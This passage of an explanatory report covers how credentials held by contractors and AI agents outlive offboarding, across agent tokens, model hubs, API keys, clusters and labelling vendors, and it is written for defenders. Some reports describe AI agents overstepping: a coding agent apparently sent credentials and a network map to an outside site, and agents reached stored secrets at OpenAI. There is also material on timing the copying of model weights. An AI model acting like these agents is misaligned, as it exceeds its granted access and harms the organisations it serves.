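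The application's developers still have to write the code that receives the event and closes the session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, also describes OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that would let an identity provider end a user's sessions by sending an application a direct instruction, such as "Unauthorize". As of October 2025, a working group was still writing a profile to help companies implement these mechanisms consistently.

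It is unclear how many applications act on these events in 2026. Even Microsoft has not extended continuous access evaluation to all of its own products, so a company would be unwise to assume that a smaller software maker supports the shared standard.

### Credentials that an AI agent holds

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out with tools. A contractor who writes code with one may give it access to the company's repository, cloud account and documents. How she connects the agent determines where its credentials are stored.

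A coding agent on a contractor's laptop needs no account of its own and can often use whatever credentials she can use there, including SSH keys, cloud keys in configuration files and tokens in her scripts. If the company disables her central account but misses a cloud key, the agent can still use that key, and a scheduled task may do so without her deciding to access the company's systems again.

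A connector links an AI service to an application such as Google Drive. If a contractor approves it from her work account, the grant belongs to that account, and an administrator can find and revoke it. But contractors often work from their own accounts. If the company shares a project folder with her personal Google account, and she has connected that account to her personal AI subscription, the company can't see the grant or the subscription. Removing her from the folder ends both her access and the AI service's, but it doesn't delete what the service has already copied into her conversations.

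Many agents reach outside data and tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent logs in to an MCP server, which then logs in to the application, for example Salesforce. South notes that the standard had not settled how the server should do this, so developers often build their own method. Each login has its own credential, and both must be revoked. If the engineer runs the MCP server herself and pasted a Salesforce key into it, cancelling the agent's login to the server leaves the key working.

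Some agents click through web pages as a person would, in a browser session the user has already opened, and don't use tokens or keys of their own. South says it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. But offboarding is simpler, because the agent loses access when the application ends the session.

### Why agents make revocation harder

Applications often log an agent's action as though the user had taken it. If a file is deleted the day after the engineer's engagement ends, the log may show only her name, and an investigator can't tell whether she deleted it or an agent did while running a task she set up weeks earlier. South recommends tokens with one field for the user who gave permission and another for the agent acting on it. A company could then also block the agent without blocking the user.

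Agents may also work for hours or days after receiving an instruction. Such a task can outlast its first access token, so developers give the agent a way to renew the token. The agent can then keep renewing it after the user's last day, as the diagramming tool can.

Access is harder to revoke when agents delegate. An agent with a large task may pass parts of it to other agents and give each a token with fewer permissions. With some newer token formats, the agent can make these tokens itself without contacting the server that issued the original. This is quick and gives each agent only the permissions it needs, but the issuing server has no record of the new tokens. If the company revokes the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to notify every service that accepts the other tokens. South calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved" and suggests limiting how many operations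 a token allows. A limit of 50 operations, for example, would restrict the damage a token could be used to cause even if revocation came late.

South proposes that companies retire an agent somewhat like they offboard a departing employee. The company would delete the agent's identity centrally, notify every connected application and transfer or close whatever the agent owned. Developers have drafted an extension to SCIM that gives agents their own records for this purpose. This approach would work for agents that a company has registered, but a contractor's personal agent has no record to delete.

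### The Accenture report

In a disputed case, WIRED reported on 29 October 2026 that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. WIRED's unnamed sources said the agent then ran on a Defense Department network for two months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*.

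According to one source, the contractor gave the agent their login credentials so it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and a way around the normal login controls. The system held sensitive but unclassified information on NIPRNet, a heavily protected Pentagon network that connects to the internet. While using the internet for its tasks, the agent appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site but reported that NIST had flagged it as high risk. WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not initially report the incident, although contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

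An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". Accenture did not say who had investigated, and the Defense Department declined to comment on its networks. The public evidence consists of anonymous accounts and a denial without published findings, so it doesn't settle what happened.

The contractor reportedly handed over the credentials during the engagement, so this is not a case of access that outlived a contract, though it could have become one. If the sources are right, disabling the contractor's login would have stopped the agent from using it, but any other password the agent had sent to the website would have worked until somebody changed it.

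## Model hubs, experiment trackers and model API keys

AI developers keep much of their most valuable material in online machine learning services. A model hub stores datasets and weights, the numbers a model learned in training. An experiment tracker records how each training run went. A model API lets a program send requests to a model on somebody else's computers, usually for a fee. The freelance engineer, who writes code that scores new models, might need a token or key for each of these.

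### Hugging Face tokens belong to a person

On Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, the client adds the engineer's existing account to its organisation, the shared space that holds its private models and datasets. Her tokens belong to her account, so a token she created two years earlier may be able to download the client's private models on her first day.

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three types of token. A read token can read whatever its owner can read, including the private repositories of every organisation she belongs to. A write token can also change the repositories she has permission to change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources she chooses, such as one model in one organisation.

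A read or write token's access therefore changes with its owner's memberships. If the engineer works for three clients, a single read token in one script can download private models from all three. When one client removes her from its organisation, the token loses access to that client's models but still works for the other two.

Removing the contractor as a member is usually enough, so the main failure is forgetting to do it, perhaps because nobody recognises a username the contractor chose as a student.

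### What each plan lets an administrator do

How much an administrator can see and block depends on the company's plan. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, *Single Sign-On (SSO)* and *User Provisioning (SCIM)*.

| Control | Team | Enterprise | Enterprise Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Basic | Basic | Managed |
| SCIM | No | Yes | Yes |
| List the tokens that members use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
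| Approve or deny fine-grained tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke a member's token for the organisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Service accounts | No | Yes | Yes |

An organisation without one of these plans has none of the controls and depends on removing the member.

By default, an organisation accepts all three types of token. Administrators can restrict it to fine-grained tokens, or to fine-grained tokens that an administrator has approved. But Hugging Face automatically approves tokens that administrators create for themselves, so if the engineer was an administrator, nobody reviewed her tokens.

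On the Team plan, a company that requires approval for tokens can deny one, which blocks it until an administrator approves it again. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can revoke a token under any approval policy, and nobody can undo the revocation. As on GitHub, an old read token that the company did not revoke should work again if the engineer returns. Hugging Face describes revocation as something administrators do to members' tokens, so it is safer to revoke her tokens before removing her.

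A revoked token still works outside the organisation that revoked it. To disable it everywhere, somebody has to submit the token itself to a separate revocation service, which works much like GitHub's. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use it to find out which stolen tokens work.

That is the right step for a token that someone has published, but it is excessive for an ordinary departure because it could stop the engineer's work for her other clients.

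### What SCIM removes under each form of single sign-on

Basic SSO adds a check on top of the normal Hugging Face login. The Team plan includes it without SCIM, so an administrator has to manually remove people who leave.

On Hugging Face's Enterprise plan, SCIM invites people who already have a Hugging Face account to join the organisation. When the identity provider deactivates the engineer, she loses access to the organisation. According to Hugging Face, even a SCIM delete request removes only her membership. Her account and personal content remain, as they should, because the client never owned them.

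Managed SSO, on the Enterprise Plus plan, replaces the Hugging Face login with the company's own identity provider. The company creates an account for each person. According to Hugging Face's *Managed SSO*, these accounts cannot join other organisations or create anything in a personal space. As with GitHub's managed accounts, a freelancer needs a separate account for her other clients.

Deactivating a managed user removes her from the organisation but keeps her account and content, and an administrator can reverse it. Deleting the user through SCIM permanently deletes the account "along with all content they created". Managed users can create content only inside the organisation, so the deleted content could include models that the company still needs. A company should therefore deactivate the account and check what its owner made before considering deletion, even though hard deprovisioning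 is the safer choice on GitHub's self-hosted product.

### Access to gated models

Some models on Hugging Face are gated, so users have to request access before they can download the files. Developers often use gates to share an early research model with a limited group. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, access is always granted to individual users rather than to whole organisations.

Suppose the engineer requests access to another developer's gated model because her client wants to test it. The developer approves her account, not the client. Hugging Face's rules for removing a member cover the organisation's own resources and do not mention such approvals, so hers probably remains after she leaves. The client cannot withdraw it. The developer can do so at any time, but may not know that she has left unless the client tells them.

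The client's own gated models need a check too. Members can normally open these without a request, but Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos* describes a setting that makes most members ask for access. A contractor who asked may have an approval in her own name that outlasts her membership. The model's owner can download a list of everyone who has requested access, with usernames and email addresses, and look for former contractors. Cancelling an approval only returns the user to the waiting list, so the owner has to reject her to stop her from asking again.

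Hugging Face's advice on running gated models can create this problem. It suggests that one member request access, create a fine-grained token for that model and put the token in the company's application. If the engineer is that member, the application depends on her personal account after she leaves. She may still have a copy of the token, and she can break the application by deleting the token from her account.

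### Lasso Security's study of exposed tokens

In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, which sells security tools for AI systems, looked for Hugging Face tokens that developers had left in public code. GitHub's search showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 matches, so he ran a separate search for each possible pair of opening letters (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). He then sent every token he found on GitHub and Hugging Face to a Hugging Face service that reports whether a token works, who owns it and what its owner can reach.

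Lanyado found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 (39%) had write permission, and 77 (under 5%) could write to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 were the most dangerous and included tokens that could change Meta's Llama 2 models, the Pythia models of the research group EleutherAI and the Bloom model of the BigScience project. To confirm this, Lanyado created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. He also had write access to 14 popular datasets and could have copied more than 10,000 private models.

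These figures come from tokens that Lanyado tested, so they are more solid than a vendor's survey. However, they measure carelessness with published code, and he did not report how many of the owners still worked for the organisations their tokens could reach. The study does show how much access one person's token can give, and a former contractor whose token still works could get the same kind of access without having to search for a token.

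Hugging Face had supposedly retired an older type of token that belonged to organisations, and its Python library refused to log in with them. But the library runs on the user's own computer, so Lanyado was able to edit its login function. Hugging Face's servers then accepted a retired token and let him download a private Microsoft model.

Hugging Face closed that gap after Lanyado reported it. He also contacted the owners of the exposed tokens, and many, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked theirs the same day. Someone who finds such tokens now can submit them directly to the revocation service.

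Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) records two later changes that reduce companies' dependence on personal tokens. Since 8 June 2026, automated build systems have been able to publish models without a stored token. Four days later, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for Enterprise organisations. The tokens for these accounts, like deploy keys, keep working after the person who set them up leaves, so the company should replace any that the engineer could have copied.

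### Reading a model and changing it

With a leftover read token, the engineer could download private weights and datasets. As with copied code, revoking the token later does not recover the files, so even a short exposure can leave a model permanently out of its owner's control.

A write token also puts other people at risk. A program usually loads a model from the hub by name and gets the current version, unless its developer has specified an exact one. Someone who replaces the weights changes what every such program loads next. The altered model might give worse answers, or behave normally except on certain inputs. Model files in some formats can also run code on the computer that opens them. Tampering with a dataset takes longer to have an effect, because someone must first train a model on it.

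If a company finds a leftover write token, it should compare the repository's recent changes with the ones its staff remember making. Download records, if the company has any, would not reveal a changed file.

### How six services treat a removed member's keys

Other AI services differ in what happens to a member's keys after an administrator removes her, as the table shows. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to language models, and Deepgram sells access to speech models. Weights & Biases (W&B) is an experiment tracker. LangSmith, made by LangChain, records the requests and answers of applications that use language models. Databricks is a platform for storing data and training models on it.

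| Service | What stops working | What can keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Personal keys; keys in the Claude Code workspace | Other workspace keys; service account keys |
| OpenAI | Personal keys, according to a customer's report | Service account keys |
| Deepgram | Every key she created | Keys that she or others created under a team login |
| W&B | No published rule for personal keys | Service account keys |
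| Databricks | Personal access tokens, once an administrator deactivates or deletes the user | Tokens of service principals, Databricks' name for service accounts |
| LangSmith | Personal access tokens | Service keys and tracing keys |

Anthropic explicitly says that service account keys survive, and LangChain says the same about tracing keys. The other entries about service accounts are inferences from who owns the keys.

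### Keys for language and speech models

In 2025, Anthropic told customers that API keys stayed as they were when a user left, because the keys belonged to the organisation and not to individuals. Anthropic has since changed its rule, so that description is now only partly correct.

According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, whether a key still works after someone leaves now depends on its type. A personal key stops working when its user leaves the organisation. A service account key works until somebody archives the service account, even if its creator has left. A workspace key, which belongs to a shared work area, also keeps working after its creator leaves. In the Claude Code workspace, however, each key belongs to the member who created it and stops working when their membership ends.

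An administrator can list all the organisation's keys and see which user or service account each one acts for. That field is empty for workspace keys, so the list alone does not show who might have a copy. Somebody has to remember whether the engineer set up the key for the nightly scoring job.

Anthropic's tool for managing members by script cannot remove administrators, so automated offboarding will fail for the people with the most access. Administrators can also create special keys that invite members and change their roles. Anthropic's rule on removal does not mention these keys. When a contractor who was an administrator leaves, the hiring company should replace any of these keys she could have copied, because she might otherwise be able to invite herself back.

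OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains how to remove a member from a project, the unit into which OpenAI groups a customer's work, but not what happens to the keys that member created there. In the OpenAI forum thread *Rejected authorization due to no access to organization*, a customer reported that a key had stopped working because the colleague who created it had left and was no longer in the organisation. This is consistent with a key being tied to its creator, but it is one case and concerns removal from the whole organisation. A company that removes someone from only one project should also delete that person's keys there. Organisation owners can see the keys in every project.

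An OpenAI service account belongs to a project, according to OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform*. When someone creates one on the website, OpenAI immediately shows its key, which by default can read and write everything in the project. As with a cloud key, the creator may have kept a copy. OpenAI can log who creates keys, but an owner has to turn the log on, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*.

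Deepgram takes the strictest approach. When an administrator removes someone from a project, it disables every key that person created, even if the customer's products are using them. Deepgram's *Safely Removing Team Members With Active API Keys* warns that this can cause an outage. The removal screen shows how many active keys the person has and how many requests those keys made in the past week, and the administrator must tick a box to accept the risk.

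To avoid an outage, Deepgram advises companies to create new keys, install them everywhere and wait at least a week after the last request with an old key before removing the user. If the company starts on the engineer's last day, she keeps her access for at least another week, but starting two weeks earlier avoids this delay. A job that runs once a month could be missing from a week of logs and then fail once she is removed.

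Deepgram also suggests creating important keys under a team account, such as engineering@company.example. Deepgram calls this a service account, but people log in to the account as a user, so it has the weaknesses of any shared login. Removing the engineer's own account does not disable any keys she created under the team account, and if she knows its password, she can create more.

### Experiment trackers and data platforms

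As with Hugging Face, a person can use the same W&B account with several organisations. According to W&B's *Manage users, groups, and roles with SCIM*, an organisation using the standard shared cloud service does not manage its users' accounts. Deactivating someone through SCIM on that service removes her from the organisation. On the private and self-hosted versions, W&B keeps her user record, and an administrator can reactivate it.

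W&B's *API keys* distinguishes personal keys, which a member can use across several organisations, from keys that belong to one organisation. Enterprise customers on the shared service can block personal keys, so that one the engineer left in another client's code can't be used to access their data. W&B doesn't specify what happens to a removed member's keys. Removal should at least cut off a personal key's access to the organisation's projects, but a careful administrator would list her keys and delete those that belong to the organisation before removing her.

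Databricks offers several ways to remove someone, with different results. If an administrator deactivates the engineer, her tokens remain on record but no longer work, and her scheduled jobs fail unless someone else takes them over. Computers she started keep running at the company's expense. If an administrator deletes her from the account, those computers stop. Her permissions return if the company adds her back within 90 days.

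Removing the engineer from a single workspace is the weakest option, because she loses only the access that an administrator gave her directly and keeps any that comes from a group. If she belonged to an "evaluation" group that can open the workspace, she can still get in, and her tokens presumably still work there. If the company deletes her in Databricks but not in the SCIM connection, the next synchronisation adds her again.

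According to Databricks' *Monitor and revoke personal access tokens*, new tokens last at most two years by default, and Databricks revokes any token that goes unused for 90 days. If the engineer leaves on 30 June, nobody deactivates her account and her token is never used again, the token stops working around 28 September. As on GitHub, a script that uses the token every night keeps it valid, but on Databricks only until its expiry date. Administrators can quickly find some leftover tokens by filtering their token list for inactive owners.

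Many companies use groups in their identity provider to decide who can open which LangSmith workspace. If an administrator only removes a contractor from her group, she loses her workspace access and role but remains an active member of the organisation, according to LangChain. To disable her, the administrator has to deactivate her in the identity provider or remove her access to the LangSmith application there. Either step works only if somebody has set up the connection to pass deactivations on to LangSmith.

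A personal access token has the same permissions as its user, so after the group change the engineer's token should no longer open the workspace. But it still belongs to an active member, and if someone later gives that member a new role by mistake, the token gains the same access. LangChain's *Administration overview* confirms that removing her from the organisation stops the token from working.

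LangSmith's tracing keys are unusual because they keep working after their creator leaves but can do very little. They can add records of an application's activity and create projects, but LangChain says they cannot read stored records, such as customers' questions. A former contractor could use one to fill the company's logs with false entries or run up its bill.

### What a leftover key can reach

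A model API key normally lets its holder query a model but not download the weights. Queries alone can still expose internal information. In March 2025, the security company GitGuardian noticed that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published an API key on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot. Some appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla, and anyone with the key could have queried those models about that data.

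An API key may also give access to files. On OpenAI's platform, a project can hold uploaded files, conversation threads and fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. Most of these are available only within their project, but other projects can also use fine-tuned models from the organisation's default project. Someone with a leftover key from a small test project might therefore be able to use a model that the company made in its default project.

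The training logs in an experiment tracker can show which settings a company tried and which failed, information that could save a competitor months. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* describes machine-learning tools that companies had left open to the internet, where a researcher found models, training datasets and sometimes raw data. LangSmith stores application logs, including the text users typed and the answers they received. Since September 2026 it has kept new records on its hosted service for up to 180 days, but it keeps datasets indefinitely, so a former contractor with read access might see material from long before her engagement.

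Prompts, the standing instructions an application gives its model, deserve the same protection as code. On LangSmith, an application can fetch a prompt by a label such as "prod" each time it runs. Someone with permission to edit prompts can move the label to a different version, which changes the application's instructions without any code change that a review of the repository would show.

Leftover keys can also result in charges. OpenAI lets owners set a monthly spending limit for a project, but requests continue past the limit unless the owner has chosen to enforce it. Even an enforced limit may not stop modest use. A former contractor's script that incurs $40 a day in charges adds $1,200 to the monthly bill. In a project with a $20,000 monthly limit, that may look like normal variation, particularly if several people share the project.

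The xAI case also shows that a warning can fail to reach the company. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Hugging Face likewise emails a token's owner when somebody reports the token as leaked, so the warning may go to a contractor who no longer works for the client.

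## Notebooks, training clusters and data-labelling workspaces at AI developers

The engineer's scoring job needs a Hugging Face token to download a model, a tracker key to record the results and perhaps a cloud key to reach the test data. These must be available wherever the code runs, which at an AI developer is usually a notebook or a shared training cluster. Researchers use both for quick experiments, so they often paste in a key to get something working and leave it there. A large developer can accumulate many stored keys. When AI agents got into OpenAI's systems, they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

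### Keys saved in notebooks

A notebook is a document that combines code, notes and the code's output. The code is divided into blocks called cells. A researcher can run one cell, read the output beneath it, change a line and run it again. Jupyter, the most common notebook software, saves the cells and their outputs in one file.

If the engineer types a key into a cell, the file contains the key. If she keeps the key in a separate settings file but prints the settings to check them, the key appears in the output. Deleting the line of code does not delete the output, which stays until somebody clears it or runs the cell again. Even then, older copies may survive, because Jupyter keeps a backup copy in a hidden folder and a code repository keeps every version saved to it.

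Notebooks also spread because copying a working one is easier than starting afresh. If the engineer's notebook has the team's tracker key in its first cell and five colleagues copy it, six people have the key. When one of them leaves, the company has to replace the key and update all six notebooks, or those still using the old key will stop working.

The engineer is also at risk if she leaves her own Hugging Face token in a notebook, because anyone at the client who opens the file can use it to download her other clients' private models. She can end that access by deleting the token, but she may not remember where she pasted it. A notebook that asks for the token each time it runs, or fetches it from a password store, avoids the problem as long as nobody prints the token.

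A hosted notebook runs on a provider's computers and opens in a browser. Several providers offer free notebooks to anyone with a personal account, so a contractor may start work in one if her company account takes a week to arrive. The notebook, its outputs and any data she saves there then belong to her personal account. The client cannot list or delete them, and disabling her company account does not affect them. The client can only replace the keys she used there and remove her personal account from any shared folders, and it has to know about the notebook to do either.

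### What stays on a training cluster

A training cluster is a group of servers that share storage and a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to free machines. The servers usually have the graphics chips that AI training needs. Each user has a home directory, a folder for their files and settings that is usually available on every server.

Companies tend to keep a departed engineer's home directory because it may contain results that somebody will want. It probably also contains her credentials. The command-line tools for AWS, Hugging Face and W&B save login details there by default, and the command history includes any key she typed in a command. If the whole team can read the directory, they can read her keys too. Deleting her account but keeping the files creates another problem, because Linux records a file's owner as a number. If an administrator later gives that number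 to a new user, the new user owns the old files and can open her keys.

Tasks that a contract engineer scheduled on a cluster can keep running after she leaves. Linux servers have a program called cron, which runs tasks at set times with the permissions of the user who scheduled them. Cron does not require a password, so locking the engineer's password does not stop her tasks. If one of them copies each day's results to a storage folder she controls, she keeps receiving company data after her last day.

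Training jobs can also continue after a contractor leaves. Many clusters limit how long one job may run, so researchers write jobs that save their progress and submit a successor before the limit. With a 24-hour limit, a three-week training run takes 21 jobs. If the engineer leaves on day 5, another 16 may still start in her name, depending on how the scheduler checks accounts. The company may well want the model, in which case somebody should restart the run under another account before closing hers.

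A notebook server that a contract engineer started on the cluster keeps running after she leaves, until somebody stops it or the machine restarts. By default, Jupyter protects the server with a token, which it prints at start-up as part of a web address. Anyone who has the address and can reach the server over the network can run code there with the engineer's permissions. Disabling her central account often cuts her off from the company's private network, which makes the address useless to her. But some researchers run a tunnel, a program that connects from the cluster to an outside relay, so that they can reach their notebook from home. The tunnel bypasses the private network's login, so an administrator has to find and stop any programs still running in her name.

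### A token that outlasts removal from a group

Clusters often control access through groups, and removing somebody from a group does not always affect tokens they already have. Open Data Hub's *Group Membership Known Issues* explains one case in detail. Open Data Hub is a set of open-source tools for AI work, and the document covers an early release of a service that lets users send requests to a company's models. The service runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. In the example, a user named Alice belongs to a group called "premium-users":

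1. Alice asks for a token. The service looks up her groups and assigns her to the premium tier.
2. The service creates a service account for her in that tier and issues the token to the service account, not to Alice herself. The token lasts 24 hours.
3. An hour later, an administrator removes Alice from the group.
4. Alice sends another request. Kubernetes confirms that the service account is valid but does not check Alice's groups, so the request succeeds.
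5. At hour 24 the token expires. If Alice asks for a new one, she gets a lower tier or nothing.

The token therefore outlasts her removal by 23 hours. It may stop working sooner for someone who no longer belongs to any tier. The service caches a user's tier for five minutes by default, and Open Data Hub warns that requests may fail once the service looks up the tier again and finds none. But the default settings put every logged-in user in the free tier, so a contractor who has lost only her premium group would still belong to that tier, and a company should plan for the full 24 hours.

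Administrators cannot use the service's revocation command on another user's tokens, because the command requires that user's own token. Open Data Hub advises revoking the tokens before removing the person from the group. A departing contractor would therefore have to run the command herself, and she could request a new token before the administrator removes her. The command works by deleting and recreating the service account, which invalidates every token issued to it. An administrator can do this more safely by deleting the service account directly in Kubernetes after removing the contractor from the group, when she can no longer get a premium token.

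### Signed storage links

Datasets and saved models are often too large to email, so developers keep them in cloud storage and share them with signed links. A signed link is a web address that lets anyone who has it download one file, or sometimes upload one, until a set time. The person needs no account with the cloud provider. The link includes the expiry time and a signature, which a program calculates from the details of the request and a secret key:

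signature = f(secret key, file, permitted action, expiry time)

The provider checks the signature when somebody opens the link. Changing the expiry time in the address makes the signature invalid, so a user cannot extend a link that way.

The program can sign a link on the engineer's laptop without contacting the provider, so the provider has no list of the links she has made. A seven-day link she creates at the end of her last day can work for a week after she leaves, for her and anyone she sends it to. An administrator who disables her login will not see the link. Disabling the key that signed it normally ends the link early, but also ends every other link signed with that key, including those that colleagues or customers are using. Moving or deleting the file also ends the link.

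An expiry date on the link does not help if the engineer has kept the signing key, because she can use it to make new links. The company should therefore disable the key first, which also stops the old links from working.

### Leaked secrets at leading AI companies

The best evidence on how AI companies handle such keys comes from Wiz, which sells cloud security products. Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Of those with a GitHub presence, 65%, or roughly 30 companies, had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify (SecureWorld, *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*, November 2025).

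Wiz searched beyond each company's main code, including the full history of changes, deleted copies of repositories, logs of automated jobs and the short code snippets that GitHub calls gists. It also looked for people connected to each company, for example by checking who followed its GitHub organisation or had contributed code, and searched their public repositories. This matters for contractors because a client is least likely to look in a freelancer's personal repositories. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation.

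One of the secrets, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz does not name. Employees' W&B keys exposed the training data for many of those models. LangChain had leaked LangSmith keys in notebooks and other kinds of file, and some of those keys carried permission to manage its organisation. LangChain fixed the problem promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not reach them or received no reply.

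The 65% is the share of companies with at least one leak, so it does not show how many secrets each company leaked or how serious most of the leaks were. Wiz studied fifty prominent start-ups, not a sample of all AI developers, and it sells products that find such leaks. Like Lanyado's count of exposed Hugging Face tokens, the figure covers leaks in general, and Wiz does not report how many of the keys belonged to contractors or to people who had left.

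In 2025, an xAI employee published a key on GitHub that kept working for almost two months after GitGuardian's first warning. When GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, the company told it to report the matter through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Taking down a repository hides a key from new visitors but does not disable it, so anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it until xAI revoked it.

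In a second case, in July 2025, Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published a key to more than four dozen xAI models, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Neither case is known to have involved a leftover credential.

### Labelling and evaluation contractors

AI developers also pay people to write example answers, compare a model's replies and test whether it will do something dangerous. Many are contractors who work through outside vendors, and they come and go in large numbers. They use a web workspace that shows them prompts and replies. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web's article about a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The vendors, rather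 than Anthropic, vetted these people.

Even careful offboarding leaves some accounts behind on a large data-labelling platform. Suppose a platform has 10,000 workers at any time and each stays for six months on average. About 20,000 people leave every year, or 55 a day. If the vendor misses one departure in a hundred, it leaves 200 orphaned accounts a year. Most would give access only to a queue of labelling tasks, much less than an engineer's accounts would. But the tasks can reveal what a developer is working on, and some include conversations with unreleased models.

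Vendors may also share instructions in ways that let contractors keep access after offboarding. In June 2025 Business Insider reported on Scale AI, a large labelling company in which Meta had just invested $14 billion. According to Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider's reporters reviewed dozens of Google Docs files from projects for Meta, Google and xAI that anyone with the link could open, and some that anyone could edit. The files contained confidential training materials, email addresses and details of contractors' pay.

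An open link of this kind, like a signed storage link with no expiry date, still works after the vendor has closed all of a departing contractor's accounts. She can open the document from her browser history. If she can also edit it, she could change the instructions that current workers follow, which might affect the data a client trains its model on.

Scale AI told the New York Post that it was investigating and had disabled users' ability to share documents publicly from its systems (report reproduced in Awesome Capital, 2025). It is unclear from the statement whether this also closed existing links. The Post found no indication that the files had led to a breach.

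### The outside access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a contractor's access let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and a small group in a private online forum got access to it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had seen.

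According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group then guessed where the model was, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

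The person involved was still employed at the contractor, according to The Next Web (2026), and used their standing access for something outside the job. The credential was not left over from a past engagement, so prompt offboarding would not have prevented the incident.

Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same event. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a platform flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their work. Mythos Preview was available this way for about two weeks, which fits the 14 days between its announcement and Bloomberg's story. But the events could be separate, because The Next Web does not connect them and the group in Bloomberg's story reportedly got in with a member's credentials rather than through a flaw.

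Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, though the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Offboarding alone would probably have missed this key, because the contractors had obtained it from the platform and it would not have appeared on a list of what the company had issued to them. If one of them had left during those weeks, the key would still have worked after the vendor closed that person's account.

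### From a leftover credential to a model's weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, covers both the theft and the misuse of frontier models, the most capable ones. Leftover credentials differ in whether they allow theft, misuse or both.

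| Leftover credential | Could its holder copy weights? | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Account in a labelling workspace | No, it shows only tasks and replies | Not needed |
| Model API key | Normally not, it allows only requests to the model | Not needed |
| Model hub token | Yes, for any private model it can read | Removing the holder from the organisation |
| Cloud key or signed link | Yes, if it covers the storage that holds the weights | Refusing requests from unknown networks; the link's expiry |
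| Login or SSH key for a cluster | Yes, if the account can read the saved weights | File permissions; limits on outgoing data |

There is no public case of anyone using a credential left over from a contractor's engagement to take a model's weights. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a download with a valid token can look like ordinary work, and a company that noticed one might not announce it. The token that Wiz found shows that one credential can be enough to copy a company's private models if they are on a hub.

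The largest developers put more obstacles in the way. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted speed

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Somebody could copy it in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, almost two days at 100 megabits a second, or about six months at 1 megabit a second. A lower bandwidth limit gives the company more time to notice the transfer, or to find and revoke the credential. It does less to protect a small model, since one with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and could be copied in about 21 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

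Anthropic lists such limits, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, among the protections in its ASL-3 standard, a set of safety and security measures for its more capable models. Its August report lists ten controls on weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report on ai.rud.is. Several would weaken a leftover credential. Privileged cloud users have to log in again every hour, so a session that was open when the company disabled the engineer's account would soon end. The systems also refuse privileged operations from unapproved locations, which would make a cloud key on her home laptop much less useful. Access to weights needs a second person's approval, which a former contractor would have trouble getting.

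These controls protect only the systems they cover, and outsiders cannot check which systems those are. According to ai.rud.is, the public version of the report leaves out caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. Controls on weights may also do little to protect datasets, training code and experiment records. A smaller developer that keeps its models on a hub may have none of these controls.

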